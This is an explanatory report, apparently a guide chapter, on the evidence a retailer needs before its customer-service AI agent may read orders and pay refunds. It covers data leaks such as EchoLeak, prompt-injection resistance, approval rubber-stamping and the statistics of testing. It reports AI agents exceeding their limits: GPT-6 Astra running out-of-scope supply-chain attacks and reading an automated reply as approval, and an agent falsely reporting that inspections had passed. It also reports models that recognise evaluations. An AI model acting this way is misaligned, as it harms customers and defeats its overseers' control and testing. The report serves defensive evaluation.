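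The model's context is also the best place to count failures, because a tester who reads only the final answers will miss any forbidden item that the model did not mention. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a paper on what agents remember between sessions, reports a test that counted forbidden items in the exact text supplied to the model. With unrestricted retrieval, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained at least one, and those contexts averaged about 2.7 each. When the software checked authorisation before ranking the results, none of 200,000 contexts contained any, and the search found more of the material that users were entitled to see.

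Software can instead search first and discard forbidden results before the model sees them. This also protects the data, but it may leave almost nothing useful. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, this method found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000, because other people's documents filled the list of best matches. A retailer with millions of orders needs the database to apply the customer filter during the search.

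Filtering in the database is also less exposed to programming mistakes. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, a bug in an application's own filter leaked data in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, while the database's filter leaked none. At that rate, the retailer would have 40 leaks a day if each of its 20,000 daily conversations involved one lookup. Database filters can be slow, however, depending on how they are written. Baig and colleagues measured a 57-fold slowdown with one version before they found a faster one.

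### The confidential-email fault of 2026

Organisations can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, and set a policy that excludes anything with that label from Copilot. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was drawing on confidential emails despite such a policy. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

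Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft accepted that Copilot should have excluded them and said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide. TechInformed reports that the public incident record doesn't include when the defect began or how many organisations it affected.

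By Microsoft's account the harm was small, but many gate reviews would have missed the fault. Customers had set the policy correctly, so a reviewer who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong. An Office365ITPros article describes a better test. The tester sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The fix had already reached the tester's organisation. Since a sent message normally lands in Sent Items, the same test in January would probably have exposed the fault.

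His email was a planted test record, invented data that must never appear. A rule may work in one place and fail in another, so the retailer can plant such records wherever it keeps data, including the order archive, attachments and staff notes. Each record should contain a made-up phrase found nowhere else, so a plain text search of the model's contexts will find any leak. The retailer also has to decide whether a reply like Copilot's counts as a failure. Confirming that an order exists could spoil a surprise, or reveal to an abusive ex-partner that somebody still shops there.

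### What can leave in the answer

Filtering the finished answer is a weak substitute for keeping a record out of the model's context. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that stopped a model from copying source text word for word. The guard eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A guard against copying can miss facts such as an address or a diagnosis because they are only a few words long and easy to rephrase.

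Liu and colleagues also surveyed 118 studies of defences for systems that retrieve documents. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached the user or an attacker could reconstruct it. Others measured, for example, whether an owner could later prove that a system had used a document. If a supplier tells the retailer that its product "protects" data, the retailer should ask what the supplier measured.

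Data can also leave by a route the user never sees. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could use it to make Copilot send out a user's private data without any action by the user. Willison (2025) recognised it as another case of his lethal trifecta.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to the security company Field Effect. Field Effect reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of real attacks. In an advisory published on 11 June, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said customers didn't need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected.

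Checking the user's permissions would probably not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot was allowed to read the data for that user. The recipient was not authorised to see it. Arceo and Narsing's permission check returned nothing forbidden in any of 90 prompt-injection attempts, but those attempts sought data that the user wasn't allowed to read. The retailer therefore needs a separate condition on what a reply may contain. If code removes outside links and images from every reply, the retailer can also better defend its claim that stage B stays within Meta's Rule of Two.

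### Logging and withdrawing a source

EchoLeak became public only after it was fixed, so customers had no chance to restrict Copilot beforehand. When the retailer does learn of a fault, it has to find out who saw what and remove the source quickly. A useful log links each login to the query, the records returned and the reply. The log also needs testing. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot was criticized in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

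Deleting a document doesn't always remove it from the index. Liu and colleagues describe research on "ghost vectors", numerical versions of deleted texts that stay in some indexes. Until somebody rebuilds the index, an attacker with access to it can turn these vectors back into text. Controls that work can still be slow, and Microsoft warns that hiding a SharePoint site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to have full effect. The retailer should measure the time between deciding to withdraw a source and searches no longer returning it, and check separately that nothing remains in the index.

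### The retailer's blockers for stage B

The retailer already has a blocker that allows no access to another customer's record in 1,000 test conversations. The full set for stage B might look like this:

| Blocker | Evidence | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No other customer's record reaches the model | The order tool has no field for a customer's identity, and the 1,000 test contexts are clean | None |
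| The agent can search only approved sources and fields | A complete list of sources, each with an owner and a permissions audit, and planted records in every store | None |
| No reply contains an outside link or image | Code that removes them, tested on 500 replies that contain them | None |
| Replies match the current order record and returns policy | 500 ordinary questions, checked by staff against the live systems | At most 10 wrong replies (2%) |
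| The team can trace lookups and withdraw a source | 100 test lookups compared with the log, and a timed withdrawal | No missing log entries, and withdrawal within one hour |

The blockers on unapproved sources and outside links allow no failures because, as with the blocker on other customers' records, correct code can prevent them. The retailer also can't take back a disclosure, and anybody who finds a hole in the code can use it repeatedly. A clean run only "bounds a rate and not a possibility", as Baig and colleagues put it, so the table also requires evidence about the design. The tests are meant to find places where the engineers didn't build what they designed.

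The accuracy condition must allow some errors because no filter can stop a model from misreading a delivery date. If all 20,000 daily conversations concerned orders, a 2% error rate would mean 400 wrong replies a day. But if the retailer measured its staff and found that they got 3% wrong, keeping the gate closed because of the agent's errors would leave customers worse informed.

The harness can prevent missing log entries by refusing any lookup that it fails to log. Withdrawal always takes some time, so its blocker allows up to an hour. If a week's 140,000 conversations were spread evenly, about 830 would take place in that hour.

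If the retailer fails to meet one of the zero limits, it can often still pass by asking for less access. For example, if a planted record from the archive of old orders reaches the model, engineers can disconnect the archive, rerun the tests and open stage B for recent orders only. Staff would answer customers' questions about older purchases until someone repairs the archive's permissions.

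## What must be shown before an agent may act for customers?

Once the agent can read customers' orders, the retailer's next gate comes before stage C, when the agent starts to pay refunds. A wrong payment costs money straight away, and a wrong cancellation or password reset can do the customer more harm. But the agent can take the simplest customer-facing action, giving a binding answer, without any tool.

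### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

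In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. On 14 February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies answer for their AI tools. The decision does not settle how much testing would count as reasonable care, since Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot.

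A cap on the retailer's refund tool therefore does not limit what the agent can promise. An agent that can pay out only €50 can still tell a customer in writing that a €600 sofa can be returned after a year. The retailer could have the harness insert the current policy text, word for word, into every answer about refunds. The model might still explain the text wrongly, so the accuracy test from stage B should include customers who push for an exception.

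### Four steps from draft to action

A company can hand an action to an agent in four steps. The agent first drafts the action, then carries it out after a person approves, then acts alone within limits, and finally acts alone without limits. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability and tools. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action.

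Their own scale has five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or proposes a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build in-house, adopts the same levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

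The scale needs adjusting for customer service because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request. At the retailer, that is the customer, and customers would approve every refund to themselves, so the approver has to be a member of staff.

| Step | What the agent does with refunds | What the retailer must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Proposes a refund, which staff decide on and pay | The drafts apply the refund policy correctly |
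| Act after approval | Pays once a member of staff approves that refund | Each payment goes to the right customer and only once, staff can stop a mistaken payment, handover works, and software enforces a spending limit |
| Act alone within limits | Pays up to €50 if the request passes fixed checks, and passes the rest to staff | That the limits themselves do more harm than good |
| Act alone | Pays any amount, with no checks by staff | |

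L'Oréal appears to keep people in charge of some actions that cost money. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Shoppers at two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can use the AI tools themselves to track their orders.

The retailer would probably never meet the condition for the last step. Feng and colleagues see a case for full autonomy where human involvement makes results worse, or where a closed environment contains the consequences. Neither applies to refunds. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Removing the €50 cap would save some staff time on expensive orders, where mistakes cost the most.

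### Applying the refund policy

While the agent only drafts, the retailer can collect evidence without risking any money. Staff already decide 2,000 refund requests a day, so the retailer can compare the agent's drafts with their decisions. But staff who see the draft first may simply agree with it. The retailer can have them decide 100 requests a day without seeing the draft, which gives 700 comparisons in a week. Where the draft and the staff decision differ, a senior colleague works out which was right, since staff also make mistakes.

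The retailer should count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. An agent that refused every difficult request would make very few wrong payments, but it would also deny refunds to customers who were owed them. Reasonable limits might be 0.5% of refunds wrongly paid and 1% of valid requests wrongly refused. The team also has to run each test case more than once, because an agent can decide the same request differently on another day.

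An agent can understand the policy and still act on the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user told the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Similarly, a customer with two coats on order could write "cancel my coat" and have the wrong one cancelled. The test set needs ambiguous requests like this, and the agent should pass only if it asks which order the customer means.

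### Meta's account-recovery tool

In a case reported in 2026, Meta's AI support system, High Touch Support, acted for attackers instead of account owners. The system helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts and could send them a password reset link. Attackers used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account's owner, then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers demonstrated this.

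Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the abuse began around 17 April, that it found the fault on 31 May, and that 20,225 accounts were affected. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this number an upper bound, because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. The reset link alone gave access only to accounts without two-factor authentication.

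According to Meta, the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The fault was in separate code that should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. The assistant could therefore have passed every test of its conversation or its choice of tool. To find the fault, a tester would have had to request a reset using an email address that didn't belong to the account and see whether the link arrived.

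Help Net Security dates the assistant's launch to March, while MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) says Meta introduced it in December. At the March launch, Meta said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, but it does not appear to have published the conditions the tool had to meet. It did publish a condition for relaunch. After switching the tool off and cancelling the reset links, Meta said it would first repair the email check, so the tool stays off until that known fault is fixed. Meta also announced a review of similar recovery systems across its platforms, but its letter does not clearly make the relaunch conditional on that review.

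In TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress says companies should ask before launch what happens if an attacker uses the tool to break in. At the retailer, an attacker might change the email address on an account, then the bank details, and then ask for a refund. Each request could look normal on its own. The retailer can remove much of the incentive by sending refunds only to the card or account that paid for the order. Its testers should still try the whole sequence, using the live version of every component.

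### Double payments and reversals

An agent that retries failed steps in a loop can easily pay a refund twice. If the connection drops after a €40 refund goes through but before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees a failure and tries again, and the customer receives €80. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference, so that the payment system recognises the second request and refuses it. The reference should identify the item the customer is returning. If it identifies only the conversation, a customer who asks once by chat and once by phone can still collect two refunds.

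Engineers can easily test this condition by cutting the connection just after payment in 100 trial refunds, letting the agent retry, and counting the payments. The agent fails if it makes more than 100 payments.

OpenAI recommends rating each tool by whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A refund is reversible in theory, but a customer who receives €40 by mistake may not send it back. The retailer could hold each payment for a few hours and test whether staff can cancel a batch during that time, though customers would wait slightly longer for their money. Cancelled orders are harder to restore, especially if the last coat in that size has been sold to someone else.

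Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a software vendor's summary of research by Anthropic, reports that only 0.8% of the agent actions in that research were irreversible. This gives the retailer little reassurance, because nearly half of the tool use was in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. A support agent writes to customers all day, and the summary's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

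### Handing customers to staff

OpenAI says an agent should pass a task to a person when it has failed too many times or when the action is high-risk. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic sets the failure limit at three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, after which the agent stops and turns to the user. The retailer might set its limit at two failed attempts to understand a request, because customers lose patience quickly. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, commissioned the poll.

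A handover to a person works only if someone is available to take it. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January businesses in the state must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. The retailer can make a similar limit a release blocker and measure waiting times against it on its busiest day. Testers should also check that the staff member receives the conversation so far, including any refund the agent has already paid.

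The retailer also needs enough staff to handle all 2,000 daily requests if it switches off the refund tool entirely. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 full shifts. If the retailer has dismissed those staff, it can't switch off the tool without leaving customers unanswered.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had relied heavily on a chatbot for customer service, began recruiting human representatives again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna kept AI for routine enquiries and gave people the more complicated ones. It does not appear to have published criteria for either expanding the chatbot's role or reducing it, so outsiders can't tell whether a measured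 failure prompted the change.

Withdrawals may be common. Sinch, which sells communications software, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, and 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer communications agent because of governance failures. The leading reason was exposure of customer data, at 31%, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. Among organisations that said their guardrails were fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch says this is because they notice failures sooner, which is plausible, but they may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw.

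### Spending limits and error rates

Suppose that the agent passes its tests with 0.5% of refunds wrong, and that the average wrong refund is €40. With $n$ refunds a day, an error rate of $p$ and an average loss of $a$, the expected loss is

$$n \times p \times a = 2{,}000 \times 0.005 \times €40 = €400 \text{ a day}$$

This forecast holds only while live requests resemble the test requests. If people began using a wording that always produces a refund, the measured 0.5% would still be correct for the test, but the forecast would be too low. If 1% of the day's requests used that wording, they would add 20 bad refunds and up to €1,000, more than doubling the loss.

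A hard limit holds however the agent behaves, as long as software outside the model enforces it. If the agent were manipulated on every refund, the €50 cap per refund would allow a loss of €100,000 a day at full volume, but €1,000 a day in a pilot of 20 refunds a day. The expected loss in the pilot is €4 a day.

The limit on the number of refunds matters as much as the cap on each one. A pilot that covers 1% of conversations includes 200 conversations and should bring in about 20 refund requests. If all 200 conversations led to a €50 refund, the loss would be €10,000. The payment system therefore has to stop after 20 refunds, or after €1,000, and send later requests to staff. An attacker could use up this allowance early in the day and leave honest customers waiting for a person, but the loss would be much smaller.

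The retailer needs both the limit and the error rate. An agent could stay under its limit every day while paying half of its refunds to the wrong people, and a low error rate offers no protection against a new attack. The pilot is also a slow way to measure errors, because at an error rate of 0.5%, 20 refunds a day would produce one wrong refund every ten days on average.

An agent can break a limit that is set only in its instructions, such as "never refund more than €50". In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios where an automated attacker pressed them to break a rule. Language models acting as judges rated an average of 47.1% of the runs unsafe. Explicit warnings about permissions and risk lowered the rate for most kinds of failure, so instructions are still worth having. Jia and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke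 failures, and ordinary customers would see far fewer.

In one scenario, an agent had to prepare the paperwork for a building permit but was not allowed to finalise the permit without a supervisor's confirmation. The agent found in the records that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. Two messages later, after an attacker urged it to keep things moving, it said that all inspections had passed and closed the permit. Whatever the attacker wrote, the agent would have been stopped by software that required the supervisor's confirmation before changing the permit.

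### Approval by habit

Human approval seems an obvious safeguard for refunds. OpenAI recommends it for payments, and Meta's Rule of Two requires either human approval or another reliable check. Automated approval is still imperfect. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model screens risky actions, but it failed to block 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic considers the mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully reviewed every action.

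Many people don't review carefully, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time. A separate Anthropic study, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that depend on an approver.

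These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. If 93% of the proposed actions were fine, a careful user would also accept 93%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, so they may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. This evidence all concerns programmers overseeing their own work, whereas the retailer's staff would be approving strangers' refunds with the company's money, perhaps while trying to meet an hourly case target.

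The retailer can't detect the habit from its approval rate either. If 0.5% of the drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. A better measure is the share of wrong drafts that staff reject. To estimate it, the retailer could plant 20 wrong drafts a day among the 2,000 real ones and use software to block their payment even if staff approve them. If staff catch 90% of the planted drafts, and real errors are about as easy to spot, review cuts the expected loss from €400 to €40 a day. If they catch 30%, the expected loss falls only to €280.

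Even good reviewers may cost more than the ordinary errors they prevent. Staff would need 33 hours a day to confirm every refund, which would cost roughly €670 at €20 an hour. The main reason to have staff approve small refunds is therefore the risk of manipulation, which could cause far larger losses.

Staff could spend the same 33 hours on fewer cases. Suppose 1,600 of the daily requests are for parcels the warehouse has already scanned as returned. Software can check the scan, the owner of the order, the price paid and whether a refund has already gone out. An injected instruction could then trigger only a refund the customer was due anyway. That may satisfy the Rule of Two without a person approving each refund, although the retailer should keep the spending limit in case the check has a bug, as Meta's did. The other 400 requests, such as claims that a vase arrived broken, need judgement,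 and staff could give each five minutes.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that approves its actions, so that the agent can't talk that model into a bad decision. People may be persuaded in the same way, so an employee deciding about the vase should see the customer's message, the photo and the order record before reading the agent's case for paying.

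## How much testing is enough to open a gate?

The retailer's blocker on other customers' records allows no failures in 1,000 test conversations, and its refund tests allow up to 0.5% of payments to be wrong. To decide whether a test result should open a gate, the retailer has to estimate how often the agent would fail with live customers. A short calculation gives that estimate for ordinary requests, but not for attacks, because attackers choose their requests after studying the agent.

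### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and the retailer tests it on $n$ independent conversations drawn from the same mix that customers produce. Each one passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

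$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the retailer can claim a failure rate below 1%, and after about 3,000 it can claim one below 0.1%. The confidence level is 95%, which means that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the retailer knew about the agent beforehand.

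For the blocker on customer records, 1,000 conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But half of those conversations involve customers who ask for someone else's details, and half involve hostile instructions in documents. The agent could fail in these two cases for different reasons, so each needs its own bound, which is 0.6% with 500 conversations. That is a weak guarantee, so the retailer also requires evidence about the design.

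If some trials fail, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. The retailer's accuracy blocker for stage B allows ten wrong replies in 500, or 2%, but an agent that just passes could have a true error rate of 3.4%. To claim a rate below 2% with 95% confidence, the retailer could accept at most four wrong replies in 500, but an agent with a true error rate of 1% would then fail more than half the time. With 2,000 questions, the retailer could accept 29 wrong replies and make the same claim, and the same agent would pass about 98% of the time.

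Repeated attempts weaken the bound. If the developers submit ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure is about 40%. The retailer should record every attempt and use new cases after a failure, since developers who have seen the old cases will probably have fixed those in particular.

### Why 3,000 paraphrases are not 3,000 trials

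A team that is short of test cases may ask a language model to reword the ones it has. Suppose the retailer has 30 refund cases, none involving a customer who checked out as a guest, and the agent mishandles guest orders. Testing 100 versions of each case would produce 3,000 conversations without revealing the fault. If success depends only on the case, not its wording, those conversations count as 30 trials. A run with no failures would then support an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

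Wording usually matters a little, so the truth lies somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a formula for data that comes in clusters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions per case, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even at $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to only about 275 independent ones, which gives a bound of 1.1%.

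The effect is large in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each model attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its 10,140 runs. Resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 results, gives a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points either way. Treating the runs as independent would have given a margin of about 1 point. The 10,140 runs therefore gave about as much precision as 960 independent runs would have.

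The retailer receives about 730,000 refund requests a year, so it can test the agent on 3,000 of them instead of rewording 30 cases to make more. Drawing the 3,000 at random from the whole year would include both the returns after Christmas and those from a quiet week in March. Rewording is still useful as a separate test of whether the agent treats rude and polite customers alike.

### Success on every attempt

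An average success rate may not show whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If eight customers a day ask to cancel one of the two coats they ordered, and the agent independently handles each request correctly 98% of the time, then pass^8 is $0.98^8$, or about 0.85. The agent would make at least one mistake on about 15% of days, or roughly one day a week.

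Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains how they built each task. A simulated customer has an identity and a history, an instruction gives the customer's goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and a database holds the true state of the account. The agent has to follow the company's policy, and Yao and colleagues grade it on the state of the database, so a polite answer earns nothing if the booking is wrong. To estimate pass^k from $n$ trials of which $c$ succeeded, *CAST* (2026) gives

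$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight trials at a task scores 87.5% for one attempt, 75% for two and nothing for eight.

The original benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Even if an agent passed every retail task, the rule of three would support only the claim that its failure rate on other tasks of the same kind is below 2.6%.

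A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecoms tasks in which the customer also has tools. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. A retailer whose agent talks customers through photographing a damaged vase should expect a similar difficulty. The latest version, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that researchers have also corrected the retail and airline tasks, so old and new scores may not be comparable. *DuplexWorld* applies the same kind of grading to spoken conversations in six simulated settings, and no system it tested succeeded on more than 67.4% of first attempts in any setting.

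The August 2026 results in *One Success Isn't Reliability* use τ-bench's measure on a different benchmark and cover newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 22.0%. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 93.9% of tasks, the highest share, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%.

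Astra's single-attempt success rate was 58.3%, which put it fifth. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Its actual pass^20 means it almost always succeeded on some tasks and usually failed on others. This pattern suits a release gate because the retailer can identify the kinds of request the agent can't handle and send them to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are harder to isolate because they often occur on tasks it sometimes completes.

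### Attackers who adapt

Like the forecast of refund losses, the rule of three holds only while live requests resemble the test requests. If one wording in a million always makes the agent pay a refund, a random test of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. Attackers also learn from each reply, so their later attempts are better than their first.

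A fairer score accounts for the attacker's persistence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that gives the attacker $n$ attempts and lets it change strategy between them. The model passes only if it withstands all $n$, which applies pass^k to defence.

In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material. If a retailer's agent did equally well and each attempt were independent, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested Astra on a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra is clearly harder to attack than Sol, but neither test result is good enough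 for the retailer to rely on the model alone.

Red-teaming means having people or software attack a system to find its faults. A successful attack proves that a fault exists and usually shows how to repair it, but an unsuccessful search proves only that a particular team found nothing in the time it had. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours over several generations of models.

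Expert testers can also misjudge what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team discovered two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first considered them useless to an attacker. On further analysis, the team combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first assessment, it would have understated the risk.

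Since red-teaming measures effort better than it measures safety, the retailer can define its blocker by effort. Two outside testers might get five days each and a full copy of the agent's instructions, and the gate would stay closed if they obtained a refund that wasn't due. Their 80 hours would cost €8,000 at €100 an hour. In a pilot where the payment system stops at €1,000 a day, an attacker who spent as much would need eight undetected days to recover the cost. At the full volume of €100,000 a day, the same attacker would make a profit within the first morning. The retailer therefore needs a longer search before it raises the limit, even if the agent hasn't changed.

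Every attack that works should go into a permanent test set. Developers will then tend to fix those exact attacks, so testers should withhold some from them. OpenAI did something similar in its fixed set of jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Two simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra gave almost opposite results. OpenAI built one after a July 2026 incident in which its agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted off-limits targets in the surrounding systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol went for those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. (The later system card puts Sol at 55.4%.)

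The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other test and published its findings on 28 September. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

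| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems in a hacking benchmark | A difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve |
| Off-limits targets | Two planted services close to the task | Simulated software projects on the internet |
| Safeguards | No production safeguards | Cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, switched off |
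| What counted as a failure | A substantial attack on a planted target | A completed supply-chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Taken alone, OpenAI's result suggests that Astra respects limits far better than Sol, while AISI's suggests the reverse. The results may differ partly because the tests counted different things. If a test counts only completed attacks, a weaker model might score better because it tried and failed. The tests also used different targets, and a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning a general rule. In a third set of results, from AISI's ordinary cyber evaluations, Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

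The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI's system card includes results from AISI in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Two failures in 500 are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%. If the runs were independent, the difference between the 12% and the later 29.2% is too large to be due to chance. It probably reflects different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

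Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The retailer could accidentally cause the same problem if its approval queue sent a standard message whenever no staff were free. Its testers should check that the agent treats such a message as a refusal.

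All these results are weakened by the possibility that a model recognises a test. It might then behave well because it expects someone to grade it, or behave badly because it believes nothing real is at stake. AISI considers this the main limitation of its findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem. In 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra never falsified a label. The rule of three would put the rate below 0.015%, but all the runs came from one simulated research task, so they have the same defect as the paraphrases. In 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

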